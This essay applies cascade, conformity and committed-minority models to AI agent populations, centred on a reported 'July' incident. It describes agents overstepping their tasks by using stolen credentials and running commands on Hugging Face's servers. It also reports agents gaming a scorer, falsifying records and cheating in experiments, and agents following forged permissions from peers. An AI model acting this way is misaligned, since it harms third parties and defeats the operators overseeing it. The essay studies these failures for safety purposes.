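The population equation assumes that every participant has the same influence on everyone, which Granovetter knew was too simple. In one of his examples, 48 of the 100 people in a crowd are rioting, and a person with a threshold of 50% is deciding whether to join. The person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers. The weighted share of rioters is then 52.5%, which is above the threshold, so the person joins.

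Harris and Topaz build such differences into an exact model. They ask how people with no inclination to harm others can end up doing so together in institutions such as police departments, banks and universities. They don't discuss AI agents, so every application to agents here is an inference.

Each member of an institution has an activation threshold, the total pressure needed to push that person into a particular harmful act. Rules, incentives and hierarchy always supply part of that pressure, called the standing pressure. The net threshold is the remainder, which must come from colleagues. A person with an activation threshold of 2.0 under a standing pressure of 0.5 has a net threshold of 1.5.

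An influence matrix lists the pressure that members feel from their colleagues. It is a table with one row and one column for each member, and the entry in row i and column j is the pressure member i feels when member j takes part. A supervisor's column usually contains many large numbers, because many people feel pressure when the supervisor takes part. The July board's main coordinator would probably have had such a column, though nobody has measured it.

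Harris and Topaz assume that every net threshold is above zero, so standing pressure alone never leads anyone to do harm. As evidence that people need a push, they cite experiments in which 18-month-old infants spontaneously helped strangers, and Stanley Milgram's studies, in which many people gave what they believed were painful shocks when an authority figure told them to. These experiments studied people, so they are not evidence about language models. The assumption fails for many of Vaid's agents, which cheated even when they had no accepted cheat to copy.

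Where the assumption holds, we can test whether k seeds can recruit anyone. For each member, the test adds up the k strongest influences in that member's row and compares the sum with the member's net threshold. If the sum is below the threshold for every member, no group of k or fewer seeds can start a cascade. Otherwise, at least one such group can.

Suppose the four influences on an agent are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and its net threshold is 1.5. The two strongest add up to 1.4, so no pair of seeds can recruit this agent. The three strongest add up to 1.6, which is enough, while the three weakest add up to only 0.8. If a harder task raised the standing pressure by 0.2, the net threshold would fall to 1.3 and the strongest pair would be enough.

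The test needs only the first round, because if the seeds recruit nobody then, everyone faces the same pressure in the next round and nothing changes. If the sum reaches one member's net threshold, the seeds that supply it recruit that member at once. One very exposed member is therefore enough to make the whole institution fail.

However, Harris and Topaz count one recruit as a cascade. An institution that fails their test might lose only one more member, or it might lose everyone. The test can guarantee that nobody will follow a small group, but it doesn't estimate how large a cascade would be.

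### Making an institution safer

A designer can repair an institution that fails by reducing the standing pressure on its members or weakening the influences between them. Suppose the strongest influence on one member is 0.9, that member's net threshold is 0.7, and the designer wants a safety margin of 0.1 against a single seed. The gap to close is 0.3 (0.9 + 0.1 − 0.7). If reducing standing pressure costs $2 per unit and weakening influence costs $5, closing the gap costs $0.60 the first way and $1.50 the second. Harris and Topaz prove that when each further unit of repair costs at least as much as the last, standard software can find the cheapest mix of repairs for the whole institution.

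For the July agents, removing the unsolved tasks would probably have reduced the standing pressure, and cutting off the board would have weakened the influences. But the calculation accounts only for safety, so the smallest repair may leave members unable to work together.

Some influence restrains people. If one person's misconduct brings an inspection or visible disapproval, colleagues may become less likely to follow. Harris and Topaz represent this with negative entries in the matrix. When the July agent went silent after trying to force a reset, its silence made others more cautious.

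Restraining influence lowers the risk when the seeds are a random selection, but it doesn't help with a guarantee, which must cover the worst possible group of seeds. Suppose three seeds influence an agent by 0.9, 0.2 and −0.4, and its net threshold is 1. If all three act, the total pressure is 0.7 and the agent stays out. If only the first two act, the pressure is 1.1 and it joins. Because the worst group leaves out any seed whose participation would put others off, Harris and Topaz count negative influences as zero in their test.

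The negative entries also cover only restraint that someone's participation provokes. An agent that posts an objection but never joins has no influence in this model, because only active members influence others. One could treat a lasting objection as a reduction in everyone's standing pressure, but that would extend the model.

### Coordination and safety

Members of an institution have to respond to one another to get anything done. Harris and Topaz formalise this by requiring every member to have some group of at most r colleagues whose combined influence on that member is at least L. They assume that harmful behaviour spreads through the same relationships as useful coordination. In Milgram's experiments, for example, the kind of authority that normally organises work led people to give what they believed were electric shocks.

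Under this requirement, a member's worst-case exposure to k seeds is at least (k/r) × L when k is smaller than r, and at least L otherwise. The best arrangement spreads the influence evenly, so that no colleague has more than a 1/r share. An institution can meet the requirement and resist k seeds only if this minimum exposure is below its lowest net threshold.

Suppose colleagues must together be able to exert an influence of 0.8, and the lowest net threshold is 0.6. If two colleagues split the influence evenly, each exerts 0.4, so the institution can resist one seed. It can't resist two, because together they exert 0.8 however the influence is split. If four colleagues share the influence evenly, each exerts 0.2, so the institution can resist two seeds, but three would reach the threshold. A single coordinator is the riskiest arrangement, because one seed in that position exerts the full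 0.8.

The same requirement can be safe for one group of members and unsafe for another. If the floor is 0.8 and the lowest net thresholds in two groups are 0.6 and 1.0, some arrangement protects the group at 1.0, but none protects the group at 0.6. Lowering the requirement or reducing the standing pressure on that group would help.

This conflict may apply to the July agents, because OpenAI had trained most of them to collaborate. A model that readily acts on useful messages from peers may also act on harmful ones. But Harris and Topaz note that the conflict would disappear if coordination and harm spread through completely separate channels. AI operators may get closer to this than a police department can, for instance by having agents accept assignments only through a channel the operator controls. This would work only if the agents ignored assignments that arrived any other way, which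 the July agents did not do.

### Groups that listen mostly to themselves

Harris and Topaz also extend the population equation to two groups. As in the tipping condition, one can calculate how many recruits an early participant would bring in for each group on its own. If the figure is 0.6 for one group and 1.3 for the other, a small disturbance would die out in the first group alone but would tip the second.

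If each group directs half its influence at its own members and half at the other group, the combined figure is 0.95 and the population is stable, because much of the second group's influence falls on people who are hard to recruit. The figure rises as members direct more of their influence at their own group. At 80%, it is about 1.09 and the population can tip.

When one group's figure, x, is below 1, the other's, y, is above 1, and their sum is below 2, the tipping point is:

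(1 − xy) / (x + y − 2xy)

For 0.6 and 1.3 this gives about 0.65, so the population becomes unstable once members direct more than about 65% of their influence at their own group. In this model, greater separation between the groups always makes a cascade easier to start. If one group has more members close to joining at every level of pressure, it stays nearer to tipping even when both groups face the same standing pressure.

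A population of agents running on two models could behave this way if agents mostly read or trusted messages from others on the same model. Testing only a well-mixed population would then be misleading. This remains a hypothesis about the July agents, because no one has measured their influence within and between models.

### How well the assumptions fit AI agents

Harris and Topaz assume that a person who starts taking part does not stop during the episode. Some July agents did stop, and Wijk and colleagues show them in a separate colour in a chart of individual agents' participation in the attack. The test for k seeds still works if agents can stop, as long as no influences are negative. Agents that stop only reduce the pressure on the rest, so if the seeds can't recruit anyone while all of them are taking part, they can't recruit anyone after some have stopped.

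Predictions of the final level of participation are less reliable. Granovetter noted that a cautious person might join a riot once half the crowd had joined but leave once more than 90% had, fearing that such a large riot would bring reprisals. Participation might then rise and fall without settling.

An agent can also influence others after it stops participating. On 19 July, agents used material that earlier agents had left in the repository. In this respect, messages are like the permanent participants in the model, even when the agents that wrote them have stopped running.

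The models also treat participation as yes-or-no, but in July it ranged from searching for credentials to running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The agent that chose not to delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials had passed its threshold for using the credentials but not its threshold for deletion. Harris and Topaz define each threshold for a specific act, which suggests modelling each act separately. A single curve for "the attack" would not show how many agents were willing to take the most serious steps.

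Fixed thresholds are the hardest assumption to defend. Granovetter expected a person's threshold to depend on the situation and assumed only that it usually stays constant long enough for the crowd's behaviour to settle. However, the working method that appeared on the board on 11 July could have lowered most agents' thresholds at once.

Language-model agents don't have sharp thresholds even in a stable situation. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that an agent's probability of sharing a post usually rose gradually as more of its contacts shared it. The probability also depended on the number of contacts and on the post. The wording of a claim can also shift the threshold, according to *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026).

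Small random errors in people's decisions can change the outcome. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran Granovetter's bell-shaped example at the critical spread of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the simulated groups of 100 reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. They then let people sometimes join too early, hold back or drop out, with an average error rate of about 3%. Every group moved towards full participation within about 25 rounds.

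Random joining fills gaps in the chain. In the example of 100 agents, the cascade stopped because nobody had a threshold of 1, but one agent joining by chance would have restarted it. This has more chances to happen in larger groups. In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, groups of 1,000 people, with thresholds scaled to match, reached full participation in about 10 rounds, while groups of ten remained unpredictable. Across the distributions they simulated, random errors sometimes allowed a cascade to continue when it would otherwise have failed, but never stopped one that would otherwise have succeeded.

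Agents that start on their own weaken any guarantee that a population can withstand a fixed number of seeds. If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of starting on their own in a given round, about ten seeds will appear in the first round alone. The ability to withstand five seeds would then offer little protection, even if the operator had planted none.

Applying these models also requires numbers that are hard to obtain. Harris and Topaz regard estimating thresholds, standing pressures and influences as the main obstacle to using their results. Granovetter suggested inferring thresholds from the order in which people join, and he describes David Dozier's test of this idea on the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier used 18 villages to learn how women's characteristics related to their thresholds, then predicted the outcome in the other five. The threshold model did better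 than standard methods only when those characteristics explained more than about half the variation in thresholds.

The order in which the July agents joined would be a poor guide to their thresholds, because the method, the agents' remaining budgets and the supply of new agents were all changing. But an operator, unlike Dozier, can extend the counterfactual test by showing copies of an agent different numbers of participants.

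## Why an agent joins: evidence, benefit, conformity and instruction

Threshold models take each agent's threshold as given, so they don't explain why an agent that would hold back alone joins once ten others have. The reason it joins affects what would stop it. An agent that treats the other ten as evidence that a shortcut works should lose interest when somebody shows that the shortcut fails. The same news would matter less to an agent that joined to fit in. An agent that believes it has received an order may not care how many others are taking part.

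### When others' actions count as evidence

People often learn from what others do, which can mislead a whole crowd. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and the tips are equally reliable, but 99 of them favour restaurant B. Suppose the one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that tip, which cancels out her own tip for B, so she goes by the 51% and also picks A. She would have picked A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. The same reasoning applies to everyone after that, and all 100 end up at A.

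Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this process an "informational cascade" in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In an informational cascade, people act the same way regardless of their own evidence. The term is narrower than "cascade" meaning a chain of recruitment, and partly conflicts with it, because once an informational cascade has started, additional participants no longer make anyone more likely to join.

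Their model carries over easily to AI agents. Suppose agents decide in turn whether to use a forbidden shortcut. The shortcut is equally likely to work or fail, and each agent wants to use it only if it works. Each agent runs a private check that gives the right answer 70% of the time. It can see whether earlier agents used the shortcut, but not what their checks showed. If an agent finds the odds even, it tosses a coin to decide.

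The first agent follows its check. If it uses the shortcut, the second agent infers that the check was positive. A positive check of its own settles the matter, while a negative one cancels the first agent's and leads to a coin toss. Now suppose both have used the shortcut and the third agent's own check is negative. It can compare two explanations for what it knows:

- If the shortcut works, the first agent uses it with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.85. The third agent's check is wrong with probability 0.3. Together these give 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.1785.
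- If the shortcut fails, the same steps give 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.1365.

The probability that the shortcut works is therefore 0.1785 / (0.1785 + 0.1365), or about 57%. The third agent should use the shortcut even though its own check indicated that the shortcut fails. The fourth agent knows that the third would have used it either way, so it learns nothing from the third agent's choice. With a negative check, the fourth agent would also arrive at 57%, and so would the thousandth.

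When the shortcut fails, a series of such agents still has about a 25% chance of settling on it, whereas pooling a thousand independent checks would almost certainly give the right answer. Small differences in the first agent's accuracy also matter. If its check were right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second agent and all later ones would defer to it. If its check were right 69% of the time, the second agent would rely on its own check, and later agents would have more to learn from.

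Such cascades break easily because they rest on little evidence. Suppose a thousand agents have used the shortcut, and then somebody posts a test showing that it fails. The test is right only 65% of the time. An agent whose own check is also negative now puts the chance of success at 41% and declines, while one with a positive check still puts it at 79% and goes ahead. A single result, less reliable than any agent's own check, is enough to make agents follow their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where growers began planting a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old kind. The share of growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

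*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), notes that watching others can pool information efficiently as well as mislead. It works better when people can see one another's evidence as well as their actions, because enough contrary evidence will eventually change what they do. The July agents posted their findings on the board, so they should have been fairly well protected against this kind of error.

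Yet the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer lasted for days. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it couldn't report whether it had passed. One credible report of a pass might have undermined the belief, but there was no easy way to post one on the board. The belief may not have been a cascade, though. The task instructions also warned that other approaches would fail, and agents could have reached the same conclusion separately from that warning.

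### Herding over songs

These models assume that people weigh evidence correctly. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do when they can see how popular each option has become. They adapted the Music Lab experiment of 2006, in which people downloaded songs they had never heard of. Each agent had a persona with its own musical tastes. The agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one.

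For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose songs without knowing what others had recommended. Each model also had 16 separate populations of 720 agents, in which every agent saw each song's running total of recommendations. Half of these populations saw the songs in random order, and half saw the most recommended songs first. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

When agents chose independently, two random halves of the group recommended nearly the same mix of songs. Once agents could see how many recommendations each song had, populations running on the same model came to favour different songs. In all 13 models, when popular songs were listed first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did.

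The totals also shifted recommendations away from what agents chose independently. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, the average model's recommendations shifted about nine times as far as people's had in Music Lab when songs were in random order, and four times as far when popular songs came first. Models that reason in writing before they answer shifted much less than the others, and more capable models generally herded less. With popular songs first, GPT-5's shift was close to the human figure, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, was more than eight times as large.

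In 15 of the 16 human populations, popularity matched independent taste more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the agents, the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first. The comparison is loose because the people listened to music and could sample as many songs as they liked, while the agents read lyrics and always assessed four songs. Hashemi and colleagues also caution that popularity among the agents might still have moved closer to independent taste in longer runs.

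The agents had read the lyrics before they recommended a song, so they had their own evidence to weigh against the totals. This resembles an informational cascade, but the experiment can't show why the totals influenced them. An agent might have taken the totals as a sign of quality or simply conformed. Nobody can be wrong about liking a song, so the totals also weren't evidence of any fact.

### How many peers it takes to change a belief

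Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, gave agents predictions about something that has a right answer, the next day's temperature in Boston. They told each agent how many of its ten peers had accepted the prediction, said that the rest had not given an opinion, and asked it to adopt or decline. They read the probability of each answer from the model's internal scores. An agent's threshold is the number of accepting peers needed to bring its probability of adoption to 50%.

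The response was S-shaped, with little effect from the first few peers, then a steep rise and a plateau. Fewer peers were needed when the temperature was more plausible. For a plausible claim, the threshold was 3 peers if they were experts and 9.4 (interpolated between whole numbers) if they were unreliable. The threshold for a forecast of 22°C was normally low, but it rose substantially when the prompt had led the agent to expect a heatwave or a cold snap.

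An agent that weighed evidence well would behave much like this. Suppose it gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and its sources are independent. Three endorsements from sources that are right 70% of the time would raise that chance above 50%. If the sources were right only 55% of the time, it would take eleven endorsements. An agent that only wanted to match the group would have less reason to care who the experts were.

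But the researchers could also set the threshold almost anywhere by changing how they described the agent. Agents described as credulous adopted even implausible claims after one endorsement, while those described as hardened sceptics never adopted any. For the main persona, the researchers told the agent to be sensitive to its peers. The models were also small (Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B), so their thresholds are weak evidence about the agents in the July attack. The number of peers was always ten, although Baumann and Starnini found that predictions fail if they ignore how many contacts an agent has.

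Banerjee and Moghaddas then let 30 agents influence one another. Near the tipping point, sometimes nearly all the agents came to believe a claim and sometimes hardly any did, even with the same claim and the same conditions. In another test, agents could also drop a belief. The researchers added permanent believers until the whole population believed the claim, then removed them. The belief persisted even after all of them were gone. Establishing a belief took more pressure than maintaining it, and this gap was widest for the least plausible claims.

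This persistence doesn't quite contradict the theory that informational cascades are fragile, because the theory predicts that they break when new public evidence arrives. Withdrawing the permanent believers removed some support for the claim but added no evidence against it. The song experiment added none either, so neither study tested the theory's most distinctive prediction.

### When joining pays more as others join

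Sometimes an activity becomes more worthwhile as more participants join, whatever anyone believes about it. Drivers keep to the right because other drivers do, without learning which side is better. In Granovetter's riot example, each person who joins lowers the others' risk of arrest.

Suppose joining a shared project uses 15 units of an agent's budget and returns 2 units for each other participant. The agent gains by joining once eight others have, so its threshold is 8. With 100 others the benefit is 200, and news that halved it would not change the decision. In an informational cascade, similar news could change the decision, because a thousand participants may provide no more evidence than the first two. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that behaviour sustained by payoffs, punishment of deviants or a preference for conformity grows more robust as more people adopt it.

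Working as a group clearly helped the July agents, because they could divide up searches. Wijk and colleagues judged that agents on the board reached milestones that even very long-running agents would probably not have reached alone. A few agents made explicit bargains, such as offering to watch over another agent's work if it did the same for them.

However, a benefit that grows with the group gives an agent a threshold only if it makes joining more attractive compared with staying out. An agent that kept to its own task could still read the others' posts, so a larger group also gave it more reason to let them do the work. The investigators saw no sign of this free-riding. Payoffs could still explain why agents contributed if the agents valued the group's success as well as their own, and some did reason that a step was worth taking because it would help their peers. The song experiment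 can't settle the question because its agents gained nothing by matching one another.

### Conforming without being convinced

Psychologists distinguish informational influence, which is following others to be right, from normative influence, which is following them to be accepted. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tried to separate the two by measuring how much weight models give to their own evidence and to other people's.

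Nine models played a clinician, a defence lawyer or an investment analyst. Each received one private clue and the judgements of one to three equally experienced advisers, and the prompt stated how often clues and advisers were right. A perfect reasoner would give every source a weight of 1. In the medical and investment tasks, where each source was right about two-thirds of the time or slightly more, the models gave every source too little weight. In the legal task, where each source was right only 55% of the time, the models gave advisers' judgements a weight above 1.55 and their own clue a weight of 0.81, so one adviser would outweigh an equally reliable private clue.

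The paper calls this excess "normative-like" and attributes it to uncertainty. But only the legal task had such weak evidence, so some other feature of legal cases could also have caused it. A model might also overweight advisers because it assumes that experts know more than the prompt states, which would be a mistake about evidence rather than a wish to fit in. If uncertainty is the cause, agents stuck on a task that nobody could solve would have been especially susceptible.

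A clearer sign of conformity is an agent that says one thing in private and another in public. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each thinks the others support it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) looked for this in groups of 20 agents discussing a policy, such as a compulsory return to the office. The experimenter gave 16 agents a private objection and made the other four sincere supporters. The agents' views were confirmed with a private question, and then randomly chosen agents spoke in two rounds of open discussion. A message from a dissenter then appeared, voicing serious concerns and asking whether anyone else shared them, and two more rounds followed.

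The experiment covered 100 scenarios and eight models. In the table, conformity is the share of private objectors who did not object in public. The last column counts the scenarios in which the share of agents voicing opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points after the dissenter spoke.

| Model | Conformity before the dissent | Scenarios out of 100 in which opposition spread |
|---|---|---|
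| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 15 |
| Qwen3 235B | 82% | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94% | 0 |

In seven of the eight models, the lone dissenter led the others to stop conforming in at most 26 of 100 scenarios. Conformity did not depend on whether the policy came from a weak signal among peers or an order from a superior.

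The design makes conformity look more spontaneous than it was. The objectors' prompts told them that they wanted to fit in and why they would seem to be in the minority. When YS removed both statements, conformity fell but still ranged from 52% to 92%. The scoring also counted a neutral remark as conformity, so an agent that hedged was scored the same as one that praised the policy.

YS argues that the models make social norms look more stable than they are among people, citing the Arab Spring and the fall of the Berlin Wall. Those examples are a biased sample, because people remember the dissent that spread and mostly forget the rest. Still, a single dissenter had little effect in this study, even though four-fifths of each group already agreed with it.

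Something similar may have happened on the July board. Agents often recognised in their private reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but those that then took part looked willing to everyone else. If most participants had such doubts and none knew that others shared them, this was pluralistic ignorance. But the July agents' doubts were their own, whereas the experimenter had assigned the objections in the discussion groups. Nobody knows whether the July agents would have acted differently if their doubts had been revealed.

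### Taking a message as an order or a promise

An agent that treats a peer's message as an instruction needs only one message to join, and its response should depend on who sent the message and how it is worded rather than on how many others have joined. The July agent that carried on after reading "GO authorization arrived!" fits this pattern, as does Zhang's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol ignored a peer's example but sometimes acted on a forged permission.

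One July agent noticed that many others were violating an instruction and decided to keep following it. The instruction was a "hold", which the board's agents used to mean a request to leave something alone until its owner had finished. If the agent had been copying the majority, or treating the majority's behaviour as evidence, it would have been more likely to break the hold too.

Agents sometimes treated the board as an authority even when nobody had told them to do anything. One agent that had obtained access to another company's cloud service reasoned that it was free to look around because no hold was in force and nothing on the board prohibited using the access. Another acted on a message because it carried a cryptographic signature, which the agent seems not to have checked.

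Promises work differently because they bind the agent to something it said itself. The agent that had volunteered for a risky experiment and then tried to postpone it was reluctant to give up its remaining budget, but it decided that "continuity and fairness" required it to go ahead. Experimenters could test this explanation by giving the same request to a copy of the agent with no earlier promise in its record. If the explanation is right, the copy should refuse more often.

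An agent may also have several of these reasons to join at once. In one case, an agent believed it had already forfeited its own task when others asked it to attempt an experiment that would probably destroy any remaining chance of success. It agreed, noting that it could no longer help itself, that it had explicit permission and that the team was asking. Any one of these reasons might have been enough, or it might have needed all three.

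### From opinions to forbidden actions

Most of these experiments asked agents what they liked or believed, and answers such as recommending a song or accepting a weather forecast break no rule. But when an action is forbidden, any number of peers may make no difference, either because the model is firmly disposed against the action or because it would readily take it alone.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found both kinds of model when it tested agents that had an opportunity to cheat. The experimenters randomly assigned each agent a peer that stayed silent, posted a message in favour of cheating, or posted an honest message. Across all models, 62.9% of agents cheated with a silent peer, 66.2% with one that favoured cheating and 55.7% with an honest one.

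These averages are modest, but the models differed widely. Among agents running on DeepSeek, 78.3% cheated with a silent peer, 98.3% with a deviant peer and 45.0% with an honest one. Two Claude models never cheated, although over 90% of their agents had seen the peer's case for cheating. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini almost always cheated, whichever peer they had. By contrast, all 13 models in the song experiment, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, responded to the running totals.

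A model's tendency to follow a crowd on songs is a poor guide to whether a crowd could lead it to break a rule. Experiments on opinions can show what kinds of information influence an agent, such as the reliability of a source, but they can't show where its threshold for a forbidden act lies, or whether it has one. Extrapolating from them could overestimate or underestimate an agent's susceptibility. Hashemi and colleagues expect better models to herd less on simple tasks, but warn that harder tasks, incentives and social pressure could make agents more susceptible.

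Vaid offers the closest test of why agents copy a forbidden act. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the shared record marked it as accepted than when the record marked it as rejected, gave no result, or showed that the acceptance had later been reversed. Simple imitation can't explain the difference, because the code was the same each time. But a mark of acceptance shows both that the code works and that the violation went unpunished, and either could have encouraged copying. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents also cheated more often on the next problem, even though its record was empty. This suggests they had learned more than a piece of working code, perhaps that cheating was tolerated.

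### Which explanation fits the July joiners

The investigators had classified the records of 100 joiners. Nearly all of these agents wanted to learn about the scorer, which points to evidence and expected benefit as reasons for joining. Far fewer had an assignment or mentioned helping their peers.

An agent could want something from Hugging Face without having a reason to expect to find it there. The agents that joined may have been confident because they saw how many others were already at work, as in an informational cascade. They may equally have been confident because of the posted proof that the method worked, which would have persuaded an agent even if only one other had joined.

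The two explanations can be told apart by how an agent responds to bad news. The board's main coordinator seemed to lose interest when the agents it had assigned found nothing useful, as an agent following evidence should. JAN183411, which became a leader of the attack, carried on in the hope that other records existed, even though it knew that another agent had searched one set and found nothing. These are only two agents, and neither response rules out the other explanations.

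Evidence that the attack might be useful is still the best single explanation for the reasons the joiners wrote down, but it doesn't explain why they set aside their knowledge that the attack was outside their task. Usefulness gave them a motive, but the agent that wrote "peers doing it" was using its peers as a justification. Classifying agents only by what they hoped to gain would miss that justification.

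### Whether stated reasons are causes

All of this relies on what the agents wrote, and a model can write a plausible reason that had no effect on its decision. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* criticises an earlier study for using models' own explanations to conclude that they follow others rationally. A model that cites "Bayesian reasoning" may be repeating the language of scientific texts in its training data.

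The July agents' reasoning has an advantage over questionnaire answers because the agents probably didn't write it to impress anyone. They wanted to falsify the record of their actions for the scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents showed little interest in altering their written reasoning. OpenAI also tries to avoid training on such reasoning, which reduces the pressure to make it look good. Both facts make it less likely that the agents were deliberately deceptive in their reasoning, but a model may still be unable to report everything that influenced it.

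An agent's stated reasons can show that it considered popularity without showing how much popularity influenced it. In the song experiment, every reasoning record from DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the songs' popularity, and the comparison with independent agents confirms that popularity affected this model. But when the songs were in random order, the evidence that popularity made outcomes less predictable was weaker for DeepSeek-R1 than for any other model.

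The July joiners typically had several reasons, which makes the problem harder. An agent with four reasons, each sufficient on its own, would still have joined if any one of them were removed, so "information about the scorer" could appear in 97 of 100 records and still make little difference to how many agents joined.

An experimenter could test which reasons caused agents to join by changing one at a time. They could tell one group of copies that the scorer doesn't inspect their records, hide from a second group how many peers have joined, and remove the assignments from a third group's messages. If joining fell sharply only in the first group, the reason nearly all the joiners gave would have been a real cause. The investigators couldn't run this experiment on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and blocked even its own researchers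 from using it.

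## How large a committed minority must be to change the majority

Overturning an established behaviour is harder than starting a new one. In the threshold models, an agent that joins never leaves, so a few initial agents can set off a long chain of recruitment. When a group already has an established behaviour, an agent that tries a new one keeps meeting others that follow the old one, and may go back to it.

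A committed minority is a group that keeps to one behaviour whatever others do. Above a critical size, such a group can win over nearly everyone, while a slightly smaller one has little effect. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates of the critical size ranging from 3.5% to 40% of the population.

### The naming game

Much of this research uses the naming game, a model of how a population can agree on a name for something with nobody in charge. Baronchelli (2018) sets out the rules in *The emergence of consensus*. Each agent keeps a list of the names it knows. Two agents meet at random, and one says a random name from its list. If the listener knows that name, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it to its list.

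When there are only two names, A and B, an agent that knows only B needs at least two encounters to switch to A. It first learns A while keeping B, and then switches if its next successful encounter, as speaker or listener, uses A.

In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) started with a population that knew only the name B, apart from some committed agents that always said A. If 5% of agents are committed, their equations predict that a very large population will settle with about 89% of agents knowing only B. Other agents keep learning A from the committed ones, but an agent that knows both names will usually meet one that knows only B. In three out of four such meetings, on average, it forgets A. In the fourth, it says A and its partner learns that name too.

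A larger minority creates more agents that know both names, and these agents help spread A because they say it half the time. Once the minority exceeds a critical size of about 9.8%, the help from these agents is enough for A to replace the old name, B, entirely. Just below that size, about 65% of agents still know only B.

When the committed minority is below the critical size, a finite population can still switch if a long run of chance encounters favours A, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the population. Above the critical size, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the population size.

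The 9.8% figure depends on the model's rules. If only the listener updates its list, the critical size falls to about 7%, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). An earlier version of Baronchelli's review, *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), gives a range of 10% to 40% when individuals differ in how committed they are. *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game* (Thompson, Szymanski and Lim, 2014) added two adjustable parameters to the model and still found critical sizes, although the parameters could change which name won. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) reports a simulation in which individuals met in groups and communicated imperfectly, and one committed individual among 327 converted everyone.

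### The human experiment behind the 25% figure

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each entered a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Members saw only their own pair's choices and did not know how large the group was. Once a group had agreed on a name, the experimenters added confederates who always used a different one.

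In five groups, confederates made up at most 21% of the population, and all five kept the old name. On average, only 6% of the ordinary players in these groups were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most ordinary players switched every time. Two matched groups differed by just one confederate, and only the group with the extra confederate switched.

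The experiment had only ten groups, so it locates the tipping point roughly, and its estimate differs from the naming game's 10%. Centola and colleagues explain their result with a different model, in which each person uses the name that would have been most successful in the encounters they remember. The length of memory matters because small samples are often misleading. If a quarter of the population uses the new name, someone who remembers five encounters will find it in the majority about 10% of the time, compared with 1.4% for someone who remembers twelve. People misled in this way switch to the new name, which makes others more likely to encounter it.

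The players behaved as if they remembered about twelve encounters, and for that memory length the model predicts a critical minority size of 24.3% in a large population. A shorter memory would lower the critical size. Centola and colleagues stress that they don't expect 25% to be a universal value.

### Conventions among language-model agents

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with language models. Agents running on the same model met in random pairs, and each chose a letter from a short list. They gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent saw its most recent encounters, usually five, in its prompt but was not told that it belonged to a group. Groups of 24 still settled on one letter, in most cases within about 15 rounds.

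The letter a group agreed on was often predictable even though individual agents had no clear preference. When the choice was between Q and M, agents with no history chose each about half the time. Yet groups running Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 settled on M in all 40 runs, and groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 26 of 40.

The bias came from how agents responded to their history. When a Llama 3.1 agent had played M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

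To find the critical sizes, the researchers filled every agent's memory with one letter and then introduced committed agents that always used the other.

| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
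| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Groups on Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any committed agents, but it took ten to make them abandon M. On Llama 2, the committed agents that overturned M made up two-thirds of the group, so they were not a minority. Claude's figure is close to the human one, but results from the other models show that this isn't a general rule.

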